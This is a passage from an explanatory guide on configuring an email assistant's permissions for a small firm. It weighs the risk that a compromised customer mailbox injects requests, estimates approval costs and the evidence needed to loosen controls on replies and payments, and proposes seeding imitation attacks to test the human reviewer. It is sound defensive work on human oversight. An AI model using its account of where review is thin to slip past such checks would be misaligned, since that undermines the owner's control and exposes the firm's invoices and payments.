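These settings allow some tasks that a fixed plan would block. If Tom's email contains a request to add a delivery date to the firm's calendar, the assistant can add it, because Maria could easily remove a false entry. If the request is for a copy of an invoice, the assistant prepares a draft and Maria decides whether to send it.

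Suppose five of the assistant's 80 daily actions now need her approval. She can review each for 30 seconds, six times as long as before, and still spend only ten hours a year on approvals instead of 27.

Some risk remains. Someone may have broken into Tom's mailbox, so the search for roof tiles should exclude folders with bank details and other customers' papers. Summaries may also contain false statements. Maria can have the assistant link each important fact to the email it came from, but this helps her catch errors only if she opens the links.

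### When to loosen or tighten the settings

Maria should decide in advance what evidence would change her mind, because after a quiet month every restriction looks unnecessary. Harmless results do provide some evidence. If n independent messages contain no attack, then with 95% confidence the true share of attacks is below about

3 / n

The reason is that with a higher share, the chance of seeing no attack at all in n messages would be less than 5%.

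With the costs in the earlier table, automatic replies to new addresses are worthwhile if attacks cause fewer than about 1% of them. To be reasonably confident that the rate is that low, Maria would need to check about 300 drafts carefully and find no attacks, which would take 60 working days at five drafts a day. She could then let the assistant send short messages to new addresses and keep checking those with attachments.

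The threshold for payments to new accounts was about 0.2%. Showing that attacks are rarer than that would take around 1,400 clean payments, or more than five years at five a week. Even then the evidence would be weak, because attackers might start trying once she stopped checking. She should keep this restriction even if she has seen no attacks.

The count is evidence only if Maria would have noticed an attack. A colleague could occasionally place a harmless imitation attack among her drafts and record whether she stops it. If she misses more than about three in ten, the earlier calculation suggests that the software should block flagged replies to new addresses instead of asking her about them.

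Other reasons to loosen a setting would be that

- the software repeatedly holds the same kind of honest message
- staff start using an unapproved assistant to get their work done
- another control, such as a lower bank limit, has reduced the possible loss

She should tighten the settings if

- a real attack reaches her drafts, even if she stops it
- she begins to approve drafts within a second or two
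- a customer or supplier reports that someone has broken into their mailbox
- the developer changes the model or adds a tool, in which case the original settings should return until she has repeated her checks

A single real attack is enough reason to tighten restrictions immediately, but loosening them should wait for hundreds of harmless messages. Tightening too early loses Maria a few minutes a day until she changes the setting back, but if she loosens too early, a stranger may already have the firm's invoices by the time she finds out.
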